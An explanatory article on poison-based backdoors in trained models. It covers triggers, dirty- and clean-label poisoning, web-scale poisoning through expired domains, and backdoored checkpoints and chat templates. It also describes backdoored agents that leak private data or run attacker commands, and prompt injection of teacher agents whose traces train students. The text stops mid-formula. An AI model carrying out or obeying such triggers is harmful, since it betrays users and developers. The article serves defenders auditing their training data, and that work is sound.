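# Poison-based backdoors in models whose training pipeline is trusted

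## What a poison-based backdoor is and what it means to trust the training pipeline

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a behaviour that appears when a particular feature, the trigger, is present in the input, and stays hidden otherwise. The trigger may be a pattern of pixels, a phrase or a file path. In a poison-based backdoor, the attacker plants this behaviour only by adding or altering training examples, and never touches the training code, the machines or the finished model. The threat concerns anyone who trains a model with software and staff they have good reason to trust, but on data from outside sources such as scraped web pages, public data sets, paid annotators or the users of a product. Someone who can write only a small part of that data may still be able to decide what the model does on inputs they choose.

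### Two tasks from one training set

An image classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes in the pixels of a picture and puts out a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability is its answer. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write training as a search for the weights Θ that make the total loss over the training examples as small as possible:

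Θ* = arg min Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ; Θ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ its label, F the model, and L the loss, which measures how far the model's answer is from the label. In practice, a program takes a small batch of examples, works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss on that batch, makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch. It fits the model to whatever labels the file contains, without checking that they are true.

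CIFAR-10, a dataset used in much of this research, has 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes of 5,000. An attacker could pick 500 of them (1%) at random, put a small red square on each and label them all "dog". About 50 of the 500 would already be dogs. The other 450 or so, such as pictures of horses and trucks, would now have false labels.

When the training program first processes the stamped horse, the model gives "dog" a low probability and the loss on that picture is high. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that ordinary training gives the most weight to the examples the model gets wrong. Every picture with a red square has the label "dog", and these pictures have nothing else in common. Weights that detect the square and raise the probability of "dog" therefore correct all 450 errors together, whereas memorising the false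 labels would mean learning them one at a time. These weights also don't raise the loss on the 49,500 pictures that have no square. Repetition helps too, because in Turner and colleagues' experiments the program took 100,000 steps of 50 pictures each and so used every stamped picture about a hundred times.

The finished model classifies an ordinary photograph of a horse as "horse". With the red square added, it classifies the same photograph as "dog", although the horse is just as visible. The square also changes the label to "dog" for photographs of ships and frogs, including photographs that were not in the training data and that the attacker had never seen.

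Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) use the horse and the dog as their illustration in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They also ran the experiment, with a red square on a random 1% of CIFAR-10 and a single target class. They trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the poisoned dataset. The number of stamped pictures varied between halves, so they could plot the models' output against it. As the number grew, the output on stamped pictures moved steadily towards the attacker's label, while the output on clean pictures did not move. In the last convolutional layer of a backdoored street-sign detector, Gu and colleagues had earlier found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was in the picture.

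*Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) describes a backdoor as a second task. The model learns its main task, which maps inputs to correct labels, and a backdoor task, which maps inputs with the trigger to the label that the attacker chose. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of the field (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), distinguishes patches such as the red square from functional triggers, which blend a faint pattern into the whole input, and from semantic triggers, which are meaningful changes such as sunglasses on a face. For a language model, the trigger would typically be a phrase, and whatever text the attacker wants the model to produce replaces the label.

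### The attacker's two conditions

In the notation of Khaddaj and colleagues, S is the clean training set and α is the attack budget, the largest share of S that the attacker can change (0.01 in the example). The attacker splits S into S₁, which they will poison and which contains at most α|S| examples, and S₀, which they leave unchanged. They also choose a trigger function τ that turns an example into its poisoned version. Here, τ adds the square and changes the label to "dog". The developer then trains on S₀ ∪ τ(S₁), believing it to be S.

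Write Perf(A → B) for the average score, on the examples in B, of a model trained on A, and let S′ be a set of fresh inputs that interest the attacker. The attack has to meet two conditions:

- Effectiveness: Perf(S₀ ∪ τ(S₁) → τ(S′)) is large. On new inputs with the trigger, the model gives the attacker's label.
- Imperceptibility: Perf(S₀ ∪ τ(S₁) → S′) ≈ Perf(S → S′). On the same inputs without the trigger, the poisoned model does about as well as a clean one would.

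Researchers usually report each condition as a percentage. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Turner and colleagues count only inputs from other classes, since a real dog with a square on it would be classified as "dog" anyway. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. Khaddaj and colleagues set up eight attacks on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy stayed between 86.2% and 87.1% across them. In one attack, which used wrong labels on 5% of the data, accuracy against the true labels fell to 12.9% when every test picture carried the trigger. A perfect attack would have reduced it to about 10%, because the model would have been right only on pictures that really belonged to the target class.

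In this literature, the poisoning rate usually means the poisoned share of the whole training set, but Turner and colleagues often give the poisoned share of one class. With ten equal classes, the two differ by a factor of ten, so 300 poisoned dog pictures are 6% of the dog class and 0.6% of the training set.

An ordinary accuracy test misses the backdoor because of the imperceptibility condition. A developer normally sets some examples aside, runs the trained model on them and counts the errors. According to *BackdoorBench* (2024), a standard collection for comparing backdoor attacks and defences, a common network trained on clean CIFAR-10 gets 93.65% of the 10,000 test pictures right. That is 635 mistakes, and a backdoored model passes if it makes roughly as many. None of the test pictures has a red square on it, so the model is never tested on the second task.

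The problem is worse if the developer takes the 10,000 test pictures from the same poisoned pool as the training data. About a hundred of them will carry the square and the label "dog". The backdoored model will answer "dog" for these pictures, and the test will count those answers as correct.

The attack success rate would expose the backdoor, but computing it requires the trigger τ. Researchers know τ because they planted the backdoor themselves. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) states that under realistic conditions a defender does not know which trigger the attacker used, or whether there is one.

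### Dirty labels and clean labels

The stamped horse marked "dog" is an example of dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker supplies wrong labels along with the trigger. The attack is strong because the square is the only thing that explains the label. It is also the easier kind to notice, because a person who looks at the picture sees a horse. Turner and colleagues found plainly mislabelled poison just by running a rudimentary filter and looking at the pictures it ranked as most suspicious.

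In clean-label poisoning, the labels look correct to a human checker. Turner and colleagues tried the obvious method, putting the square only on pictures that really are dogs, and it mostly failed. Even when they stamped a quarter of the target class, 1,250 pictures, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten target classes. A dog with a square in the corner is still easy to recognise as a dog, so the model can fit the label from the animal, and training does little to make it use the square.

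To fix this, they made the pictures harder to classify before adding the trigger, while keeping the changes small enough that a person would still accept the label. One version used a generative model to shift each picture part of the way towards another class, and the other added adversarial perturbations, small changes to the pixels that raise the error of a separately trained model. The second version worked better, with 75 altered pictures, 0.15% of the training data, giving an attack success rate above 50% for half of the classes. The training record supports the explanation. When they removed the trigger from the poisoned pictures, the model's loss on them stayed high throughout training, which means that the model was relying on the trigger to fit those labels and had not learned the rest of the picture.

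Stronger alterations made the attack more successful but the labels less believable, so Turner and colleagues chose a limit at which every picture they inspected still matched its label. An attacker can also use a trigger that looks less artificial than a square. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and kept the label "cat". Adding a hat to other pictures then made the model more likely to label them "cat". A reviewer would have little reason to remove a correctly labelled picture of a cat in a hat.

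The kinds of poisoning a developer faces depend on who assigns the labels. Contributors who submit pictures with labels attached can use both kinds. If the developer's own annotators label everything, an outsider who supplies only the pictures can use only the clean-label kind.

### Neighbouring attacks

People also use the word "poisoning" for attacks that are not backdoors. One of the three goals that Cinà and colleagues distinguish is indiscriminate poisoning, which makes the model worse in general, for instance by flipping labels so that a street-sign classifier confuses stop signs with speed limits. An accuracy test is good at catching this, because the attack aims to reduce accuracy. Turner and colleagues add that such attacks tend to work only on simpler models, since a large network can memorise the bad examples and still do well on the rest. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Cinà and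 colleagues give as a case of poisoning in practice, learned offensive statements from the people who talked to it. Tay had no secret trigger, and the damage was easy to see.

Targeted poisoning aims at test inputs chosen in advance. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed that an attacker with no control over labels can change a classifier's answer on one specific picture without degrading its overall performance. An accuracy test will miss this, just as it misses a backdoor. The attacker does not have to alter the picture at test time, but the attack works only on that picture, while a backdoor works on any input to which the attacker can add the trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov distinguish the two on this basis, since targeted attacks only need the model to memorise, whereas a backdoor has to generalise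 to inputs outside the training data.

An evasion attack changes only the input to a trained model, and in an image the change can be too small for a person to see. A backdoor attacker must control some of the training data as well as a later input. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists these as separate capabilities.

### From the dishonest trainer to the dishonest contributor

Early researchers of backdoors in neural networks studied a more powerful attacker. Because training was expensive, many users rented it as a service or downloaded a ready-made model, and Gu and colleagues asked what a dishonest supplier could do. In their main scenario, the user sends the supplier a training set and a description of the network, receives weights, and accepts them if accuracy on a private test set is high enough. The supplier may do anything that passes this check, including setting the weights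 by hand.

Their results made the subject known. On handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the corner was enough to change the model's answer. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so they concluded that "validation testing alone is *not* sufficient" to detect the attack. A backdoored street-sign detector classified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker on them as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake, with 95% confidence, on a photograph of a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck to it. In a third experiment, on downloaded models, they retrained a backdoored detector of American signs on clean Swedish ones. The retrained detector's accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary pictures and 61.6% on pictures with the trigger.

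Gu and colleagues planted these backdoors mainly by poisoning the training set, but they also used a dishonest trainer's control over training. For some of the digit attacks, they had to change the step size and batch size before training would converge, which someone who only contributes data cannot do. They also had little reason to limit how much data they poisoned, and they reported as notable that the attack succeeded with "only" 10% of the training set poisoned. Turner and colleagues later repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with standard training and found that poisoning about 75 of the 50,000 training images was enough.

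A few months after *BadNets*, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) turned to an attacker who only supplies data. It studied face recognition of the kind that might unlock a door or a payment app. The attacker knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data and can add only a few examples. With around 600,000 training images of 1,283 people, some 50 poisoned ones were enough for a success rate above 90%. Chen and colleagues used a fairly strict rule, counting an answer only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85. In one version, the trigger was a pair of sunglasses, and the system identified anyone wearing them as the person the attacker had picked.

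Five poisoned images were enough when the backdoor had to work only for one photograph and slightly noisy copies of it. This case is similar to targeted poisoning, which is probably less distinct from backdoor attacks than the definitions suggest.

Trusting the training pipeline means assuming that the attacker can write some of the training data and nothing else, as in the setting of Chen and colleagues. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe a trained model as θ = M(D, λ), where M is the training algorithm, D the data and λ the settings. The attacker can replace D with a partly poisoned version, but the algorithm, the settings, the random numbers, the hardware and any starting weights remain as the developer chose them. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) lists three ways to plant a backdoor: poisoning only the data, poisoning the data while also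 interfering with training, and modifying the model directly. Only the first is compatible with a trusted pipeline.

The assumption limits what the attacker can change in training, but the attacker may still know how the model is trained. Chen and colleagues assumed the attacker has no such knowledge, while Turner and colleagues assumed full knowledge of the architecture and training procedure, reasoning that most developers use the same standard ones. It is safer for a defender to assume full knowledge too. To use the backdoor, the attacker must also be able to give the deployed model an input containing the trigger, or have someone else do so.

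A training pipeline can be trusted even if an outside service runs it or the attacker is an employee. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov allow training at an outside service, provided that the service is trustworthy. Chen and colleagues expected the poison to come from an insider on the data-collection team. The assumption holds when an employee can only add pictures to the training set, but not when the employee can also edit the training script.

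The starting weights are the easiest part of the pipeline to overlook. Cinà and colleagues count fine-tuning among the cases where the user controls the training process, but note that the user typically downloads the pretrained model from an untrusted source. The user can therefore run every fine-tuning step honestly and still start from weights that someone else has tampered with, as in the Swedish street sign example. Developers who build on a downloaded checkpoint (a saved set of weights) can call their pipeline trusted only if they have separate reasons to trust whoever made the checkpoint.

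## Finding out who can write to each part of the pipeline

Starting weights are only one of the inputs to a training run. To check whether a pipeline can be trusted, a developer can list every input and record who could have changed it before the training program read it.

A list of who can write to the training data needs more than the supplier's name, because a data vendor may have bought part of its collection from another vendor or scraped it from the web. If it scraped web pages, the people who wrote them belong on the list too. So do people whose contributions need someone else's approval, since clean-label poisoning is designed to get past a reviewer.

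The people who can change the data also vary over time. Some picture datasets are lists of links with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. The people who compiled the list can change the captions. The owner of a website can change the picture behind a link years after the compilers looked at it, and so can anyone who breaks into the site or buys its address once the registration lapses. After the download, only people with access to the developer's own disks can change the copy, and they are the only people in this example whom the assumption of a trusted pipeline covers.

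The table does the same for the usual inputs to a large model. It includes the bottom row, which is not a training input, because the attacker also has to deliver the trigger.

| Input | Who can usually change it | What they could do | Still possible with a trusted pipeline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text and pictures | Anyone who can publish or edit a page, or take over its address | Add poisoned examples, with wrong labels if captions serve as labels | Yes |
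| Purchased data | The vendor, its staff and its own suppliers | Add poisoned examples with correct or wrong labels | Yes |
| Contractors' labels | The contractors, and anyone who can use their accounts | Give false labels to examples that share a feature | Yes |
| Human feedback | Users and paid raters | Reward bad answers when a trigger is present | Yes |
| Agent traces (records of an agent's steps) | Whoever supplies the traces, and the owners of websites and tools the agent used | Pair a trigger with a harmful action | Yes |
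| Starting checkpoint | Its publisher, and anyone who can replace the file | Deliver a model that already has a backdoor | No, if there are separate reasons to trust the publisher; otherwise yes |
| Training code, libraries and settings | Engineers and the maintainers of outside software | Change the loss, the data or the network's structure | No |
| Random seeds and the order of the data | Whoever controls the training script or its random numbers | Plant a backdoor through the randomness of training | No |
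| Weights in storage | Staff or intruders with write access | Edit the weights or swap in another model | No |
| Inputs to the finished model | Users, and authors of anything the model reads | Supply a trigger, or carry out an evasion attack | Yes |

A contractor who assigns labels but cannot alter the pictures could still plant a backdoor by using as the trigger a feature that some of the pictures already have. For instance, they could give everyone in sunglasses the same name.

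One person may also appear in several rows, such as an employee who can both add data and edit the training script. The developer should judge that person by the most dangerous of those rows. Each "no" in the last column depends on the assumption of trust, so each needs its own evidence.

### Full and partial control

The last column follows a distinction that Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) drew in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, a survey of work on image and video classifiers. They call the attacker Eve, the honest trainer Alice and the user Bob.

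Under full control, Eve trains the model, like the dishonest supplier that Gu and colleagues studied. She can poison the data, assign any labels, choose the training settings and write a loss function that makes the backdoor easier to plant. Bob can act only once he has the model. He can watch its inputs and outputs and, in some cases, look at its weights.

Under partial control, Alice trains the model. Eve can interfere only with the collection of data and sometimes with the labels, although she may know the network's architecture, the loss function and the settings. Guo and colleagues write the weights that Alice ends up with as

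θ = arg min [ Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) + Σⱼ L(f(x̃ⱼ; θ), ỹⱼ) ]

The first sum runs over the clean examples and the second over the poisoned ones. Both use the same loss L, which Alice would have used anyway. Eve affects the result only through the poisoned inputs x̃ⱼ and, if she can set them, the labels ỹⱼ. With full control, she could also change L, for example to give her own examples a hundred times the weight of the others. To get the same effect, a contributor would have to submit every poisoned example a hundred times, and Alice can easily find duplicates.

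A developer with a trusted pipeline is in Alice's position, which is better than Bob's. Both can screen incoming inputs for triggers and examine the finished model for a backdoor, but Alice can also search the training set, remove what looks poisoned and retrain. Eve therefore has to make her poison resemble ordinary data. Guo and colleagues expect anyone who inspects the training set to notice an attack that uses wrong labels, unless the poisoned share is very small. That is plausible for 50,000 photographs, but less so for hundreds of millions of scraped pictures, most of which no employee will ever see.

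The survey distinction between poisoning the data and changing the model directly does not identify who can carry out an attack, because a dishonest trainer may use poisoned data too. In one attack that Guo and colleagues describe, the attacker puts 10 poisoned pictures into each training batch of 128. Somebody who only contributes data cannot decide what goes into a batch, and would have to poison nearly 8% of the training set to reach that proportion on average. A developer reading about an attack that "only poisons the data" should check who formed the batches and chose the settings before concluding that an outsider could do it.

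Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could give a capable agent model a hidden behaviour by editing fewer than ten neurons. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining and that the trigger makes the agent execute the attacker's command. Microsoft also found that frontier AI agents can identify the anomalous edits. Guo and colleagues left direct changes to the weights out of their survey as inflexible and of limited interest, but that judgement now looks dated. An outsider cannot use Lazarus against a trusted pipeline as long as only the developer can write to the place where the weights are kept.

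### The categories used by NIST and the EU

Official documents make similar distinctions, though the boundaries vary. NIST's March 2025 taxonomy, AI 100-2 E2025, classifies attacks partly by when they happen and what the attacker controls. It separates data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model and its parameters, and distinguishes both from evasion, which happens after training.

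NIST lists six attacker capabilities, and most of them correspond to rows of the table. "Training data control" covers web text, purchased data, labels, feedback and traces. "Model control" covers the starting checkpoint and the stored weights. "Source code control" covers the training code, in which NIST includes the random number generator and third-party libraries. "Testing data control" lets an attacker change the inputs to the finished model, and "query access" lets them send it inputs and see the answers. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction that prevents the attacker from choosing the labels of the poisoned examples, so they must use clean-label poisoning.

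Backdoors fall under more than one of NIST's categories because data poisoning, model poisoning and control of the source code can all produce them. A developer who finds a backdoor therefore cannot tell from its existence alone which row of the table applies.

The EU's AI Act requires security measures against these attacks in high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of the training dataset ("data poisoning"), manipulation of pre-trained components used in training ("model poisoning"), and inputs designed to make the model err ("adversarial examples or model evasion").

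NIST and the Act define "model poisoning" a little differently. A tampered checkpoint counts under both. NIST also applies the term to malicious weight changes sent in by a participant in shared training, which are not obviously a "pre-trained component" in the sense of the Act. A company that reports it has dealt with model poisoning should say which of these it means.

Article 15 does not apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. It delayed the high-risk obligations until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and education, and until 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives both dates.

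### How outsiders reach the data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known demonstration that strangers can write to large training sets. It describes two attacks, neither of which involves breaking into a system.

One attack exploits datasets that consist of captions and links to pictures. An attacker buys some of the expired domains that the links point to, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the attacker's pictures with the original captions. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned pictures. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures. The 0.01% share is slightly larger than the share Chen and colleagues needed to backdoor their face-recognition model, although the two kinds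 of training are too different for a direct comparison.

The other attack targets sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Volunteers there remove most vandalism quickly, but many developers train on a copy of the site that its operators make at regular intervals. If an attacker can predict when the copying program will reach an article, they can make a harmful edit just before then. Volunteers may reverse the edit within minutes, but it will remain in the copy.

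The $60 figure applies to that period and those datasets, and the cost of a similar attack today depends on which addresses have lapsed since. NIST still warns that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public data used for training.

Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers and recommended inexpensive defences. For lists of links, maintainers can publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and users can discard any download that does not match. For editable sites, maintainers can copy articles in a random order or hold edits back long enough for volunteers to review them. A developer should check whether their version of a dataset has these protections, because an older copy may lack them even if the maintainers have since added them to the current one.

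A matching hash shows only that a picture is the same one the compilers saw. If the attacker's picture was already online when the compilers made the list, its hash will match. Hashes also don't help a developer who collects pages directly from the web.

Poisoned web text can also affect a model whose later training is clean. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) poisoned only the general text used for pretraining, then used clean training to turn the models into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The agents still ran the attacker's command when the trigger appeared. Checking the fine-tuning data, which is much smaller and easier to read, would not have revealed the poison.

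In other fields, people submit data as a normal part of the service. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can send a file to a threat-intelligence platform, and antivirus software or some other outside process labels it. The sender controls the file but not the label, as in a clean-label attack. Industrial plants often retrain the systems that detect attacks on their equipment on recent sensor readings, because normal readings drift over time. An attacker who imitates corrupted sensors while those readings are being collected can teach the detector to ignore a real attack later. NIST classes this as an attack on the detector's general performance and not as a backdoor, but the poisoned data enters the training set in the same way.

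Users of a chatbot can write to its training data if the company trains on their ratings. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes how attackers could lead a model into giving undesirable answers and then reward those answers with a thumbs-up. To plant a backdoor this way, they would presumably have to reward such answers only in conversations that contain the trigger. They would also need enough ratings to affect training despite all the other users' ratings, so a company can limit the risk by capping each account's influence.

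Finally, the data a reviewer sees may differ from the data the model trains on. Image models usually take pictures of a fixed size, so the training program shrinks larger ones first. Guo and colleagues describe a way to make a picture whose content changes dramatically when software shrinks it. The reviewer sees a harmless full-size picture, while the model trains on a different small one. The developer can avoid this by reviewing the data after all such processing.

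### Building on somebody else's checkpoint

The publisher of a downloaded checkpoint fully controlled the training that produced it, so a developer who fine-tunes it is in Bob's position, even if they carefully do everything Alice does.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied supplying an already backdoored model as one of three ways to attack the training of AI agents. They prepared backdoored models and then fine-tuned them on clean data, as an unsuspecting user would. For customer-service tasks, they poisoned half of the data used to prepare the model and took the clean fine-tuning data from a different domain, airline bookings. For web browsing, they poisoned a quarter. They report that the attack was effective. These shares are far larger than an outside contributor could hope to poison, but a dishonest model publisher can poison any share they like.

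A checkpoint usually comes with other files that can also carry an attack. One is the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) tested an altered template with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. When a developer's request contained a certain ordinary phrase, the template added a hidden instruction, and the agent put a link to the attacker's code into the web application it was building. In five trials without the phrase, inspection of every generated file found nothing unusual. The model had not been trained to do anything malicious, so searching the training data or the weights could not have revealed the cause.

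Finding a backdoor in the weights requires a different search. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes such a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned, as opposed to malicious code that is executed. A scanner that looks for dangerous code in a checkpoint might catch a bad template, but it doesn't look for learned behavior in the weights.

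Developers often rely on signatures and checksums to decide whether to trust a download. These help detect a replaced file, which is why *AI Integrity* recommends checksums and signed checkpoints at each stage of development. They prove that the file is the one the publisher released, but not that the publisher was honest or that the publisher's own data was clean. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, similarly says that records of origin improve transparency but do not by themselves establish that a model behaves safely.

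A poisoned dataset and a poisoned checkpoint can do the same harm to a coding agent. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers published *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report on attacks through post-training, the stage that turns a language model into an assistant or agent. *Trained to betray* discusses how either source can trigger remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on somebody else's machine. If the training pipeline is trusted, only the dataset can be the source of the attack. A team that downloads both its starting model and its examples has to investigate two suppliers, because clean results for one don't show that the other is safe.

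### Federated learning

In federated learning, many participants train a model together without sharing their data. A server sends out the current weights, each participant trains on local data and returns its weight changes, and the server combines them. Phone makers, for instance, can improve a keyboard this way without collecting what people type.

A dishonest participant can do more than a dishonest contributor of data. Suppose the server takes a simple average of the changes u₁, u₂, …, uₙ from n participants:

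u = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

A participant who wants to add a particular change v to the shared model can send n × v, where n is the number of participants. The server divides by n when it averages the changes, which leaves v at full strength alongside the others' averaged changes. With 100 participants, the submitted change is 100 times larger than its intended effect. The server can refuse unusually large changes, but the participant still chooses the direction of the change and need not have trained on any data.

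This is why NIST places malicious updates under model poisoning. Ordinary federated learning does not meet the definition of a trusted pipeline, because outsiders carry out part of the training. If the server could reliably confirm that each device ran the approved program unchanged, participants could influence only their local data. This would again be a case of partial control, and results about poisoned datasets would apply. Without such confirmation, a study showing that a certain amount of poisoned data is harmless gives little assurance, because the attacker isn't limited to poisoning data.

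### Customers of a fine-tuning service

Some companies fine-tune their models on examples that a customer uploads. Whether the pipeline is trusted depends on whose point of view is used. The company trusts its own code and staff, and treats the customer as an outsider who controls all of the fine-tuning data. The customer may trust the data, but the company has full control of the training.

A customer who plants a backdoor in a model that nobody else uses mostly harms themselves. The risk to others starts when the customer offers the model to the public or the company mixes data from several customers. An honest customer can also pass on poison unknowingly, for instance by uploading traces from an outside supplier.

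Boisvert and colleagues tested a close equivalent, in which the attacker poses as a data provider and supplies records of an agent's observations and actions. In a poisoned record, one observation contains a trigger, and the next action sends private information to the attacker's server. The researchers mixed poisoned records into about 4,000 clean examples of retail customer service, and in a second experiment into about 45,000 examples of web browsing, then fine-tuned models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on the mixtures.

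An attack counted as successful only if the agent performed the harmful action with the attacker's own web address, so that the data would have reached the attacker. A small number of poisoned demonstrations produced an agent that leaked confidential information in over 80% of cases while still doing its normal tasks. The attacker could do this without knowing the weights, the random seeds or the details of the training run, but had to know the format of the agent's observations and which actions it could take, because an agent cannot carry out a command that its software does not recognise. That information is easy to find for agents built on public frameworks.

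Boisvert and colleagues also tried four guardrail models, which check an agent's behaviour for signs of danger, and one defence based on the weights. None of the five reliably detected or prevented the leak, partly because sending data to another server is normal for many agents, and whether it is harmful depends on what they send and to whom. A fine-tuning service could restrict the addresses agents can contact, but the researchers point out that an attacker could then aim for another harmful action, such as deleting data or changing permissions.

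### A teacher agent on hostile web pages

Collecting examples from people is expensive, so developers increasingly have a strong "teacher" agent carry out tasks and then train a cheaper "student" on the traces. Since the developer's own agent produces all the traces, it would be natural to mark them as internal.

Boisvert and colleagues' third attack, environment poisoning, begins with a web page or tool that the attacker controls. The attacker hides a trigger in it, along with an instruction to the teacher. When the teacher reads the page, it follows the instruction and performs a harmful action. The developer's software records the page and the action together, and the student learns from the record. Later, the student performs the action when it sees the trigger, even without the instruction.

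These hidden instructions, called prompt injections, normally affect an agent only while it is reading the page. Here, the effect lasts because it enters the training data. In the retail experiment, the researchers set the rate of poisoned traces at 5% (200 of 4,000). In the web-browsing experiment, it was 2.3% (1,242 of about 54,000). They report that this attack was also effective.

These rates deserve some caution because the researchers chose how often the teacher encountered a hostile page, which an attacker on the open web can't do. To reach 2.3% of the traces, the attacker would need to control pages that the teacher visits regularly, or a very large number of pages. Boisvert and colleagues suggest an attacker with a large pool of websites. The experiment shows what happens once a teacher has collected that many bad examples, but not how hard it is for an attacker to get them there.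 A developer can estimate that difficulty by counting how many of the agent's recorded traces include pages from any single owner.

*Malice in Agentland* also presents environment poisoning as the first attack of its kind that needs no direct access to the training pipeline, but an attacker who buys an expired web address and waits for the developer to download the poison has no such access either. Environment poisoning is new in that the developer's own agent produces the bad example, so a record of the trace's origin would show a trusted source.

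Environment poisoning still counts as a poison-based backdoor as long as the attacker can change only training examples, which depends on what the teacher is allowed to do. If the teacher runs on the training machines and can edit files or install software, a hostile page might cause it to change the training code as well. Whoever wrote that page would then belong in the row for code, and the pipeline would no longer be trusted. Developers should run the teacher on separate machines and let it write only to its own traces.

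### The record of real incidents

The backdoors described so far are ones that researchers planted in models they had set up for the purpose. Criminals and pranksters have also carried out confirmed attacks, but the cases below belong to related categories of attack.

In November 2026, an attacker got two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework onto PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. Versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 stole credentials for Azure, Azure DevOps and GitHub Actions when Python started, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*. "Poisoned" here refers to ordinary malicious code, not training data. The attack is still relevant to anyone who relies on a trusted pipeline, because such credentials can give access to the systems where a company keeps its code and weights. A thief who used them would have far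 more power than someone who can only contribute training examples.

Model files have carried malicious code too. In 2024, David Cohen of the security company JFrog reported that attackers had targeted data scientists with harmful models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. He used "backdoor" in the usual computer security sense of secret access to a machine. Loading the file was dangerous regardless of what the model had learned.

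More evasion attacks than poisoning attacks have been documented. NIST reports that ID.me, an identity-checking service used by several US states, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or showed pictures of somebody else to claim unemployment benefits. Tay was a real case of poisoning, but it had no trigger.

None of these cases is a poison-based backdoor in a deployed model, and they can't be used to estimate how common such backdoors are. Stolen credentials and fraudulent benefit claims leave traces that investigators know how to look for. But a backdoored model passes its accuracy tests, and its owner may have no reason to suspect anything until somebody uses the trigger. Even then, a single harmful answer could look like an ordinary mistake, and the owner could trace its origin only if they had kept the training data.

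## Estimating how much poison is enough and whether it survives clean training

An outsider who can add data to a training set must add enough poison for the backdoor to work. Turner and colleagues needed about 75 poisoned images among 50,000, and Chen and colleagues about 50 among 600,000, so the larger training set did not require more poison. The two experiments used different images, models and measures of success, so the similarity could be a coincidence. Later researchers studied directly whether larger training sets require more poison, using proofs for simple models and large training runs for language models.

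### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, asked what a model needs in order to learn a second task without getting worse at the first. One of their illustrations is a spam filter. Suppose the filter describes each email with two numbers. The number x₁ is positive for ordinary mail and negative for spam, and x₂ counts a special character that normal emails never contain. The filter computes

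score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and lets the email through if the score is positive. In clean data x₂ is always 0, so the weight w₂ has no effect on any clean email, and training can set it to anything. An attacker now adds some spam that contains the character, with the label "not spam". If w₁ is 1 and a spam email has x₁ = −3 and x₂ = 1, any w₂ above 3 gives it a positive score. Training can fit the false labels by raising w₂, and every clean email keeps the score it had before.

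Manoj and Blum call this kind of room "memorization capacity", the largest number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs to which a model of a given type can assign any labels while still giving the right answer on real data. They prove that a backdoor attack exists if the triggered inputs can form at least one such group, and that no attack can meet their definition of success if the capacity is zero. A capacity of k allows k different backdoors at once. A linear classifier with d features has a capacity of at least d − s if its clean data vary in only s of them. The spam filter has d = 2 and s = 1, so its capacity is at least 1.

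Some models have no spare capacity, such as certain linear classifiers whose clean data fill a solid region of the input space. But clean data that fill the space do not always protect a model. Manoj and Blum also consider a classifier that divides the numbers between 0 and 1 into alternating intervals of "yes" and "no". If it may use more intervals than the true labels need, it can use the extra ones for tiny regions where clean data almost never fall.

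Their result on quantity is more useful to a developer. The number of poisoned examples that is enough for an attack is proportional to

(V + log(1/δ)) / ε

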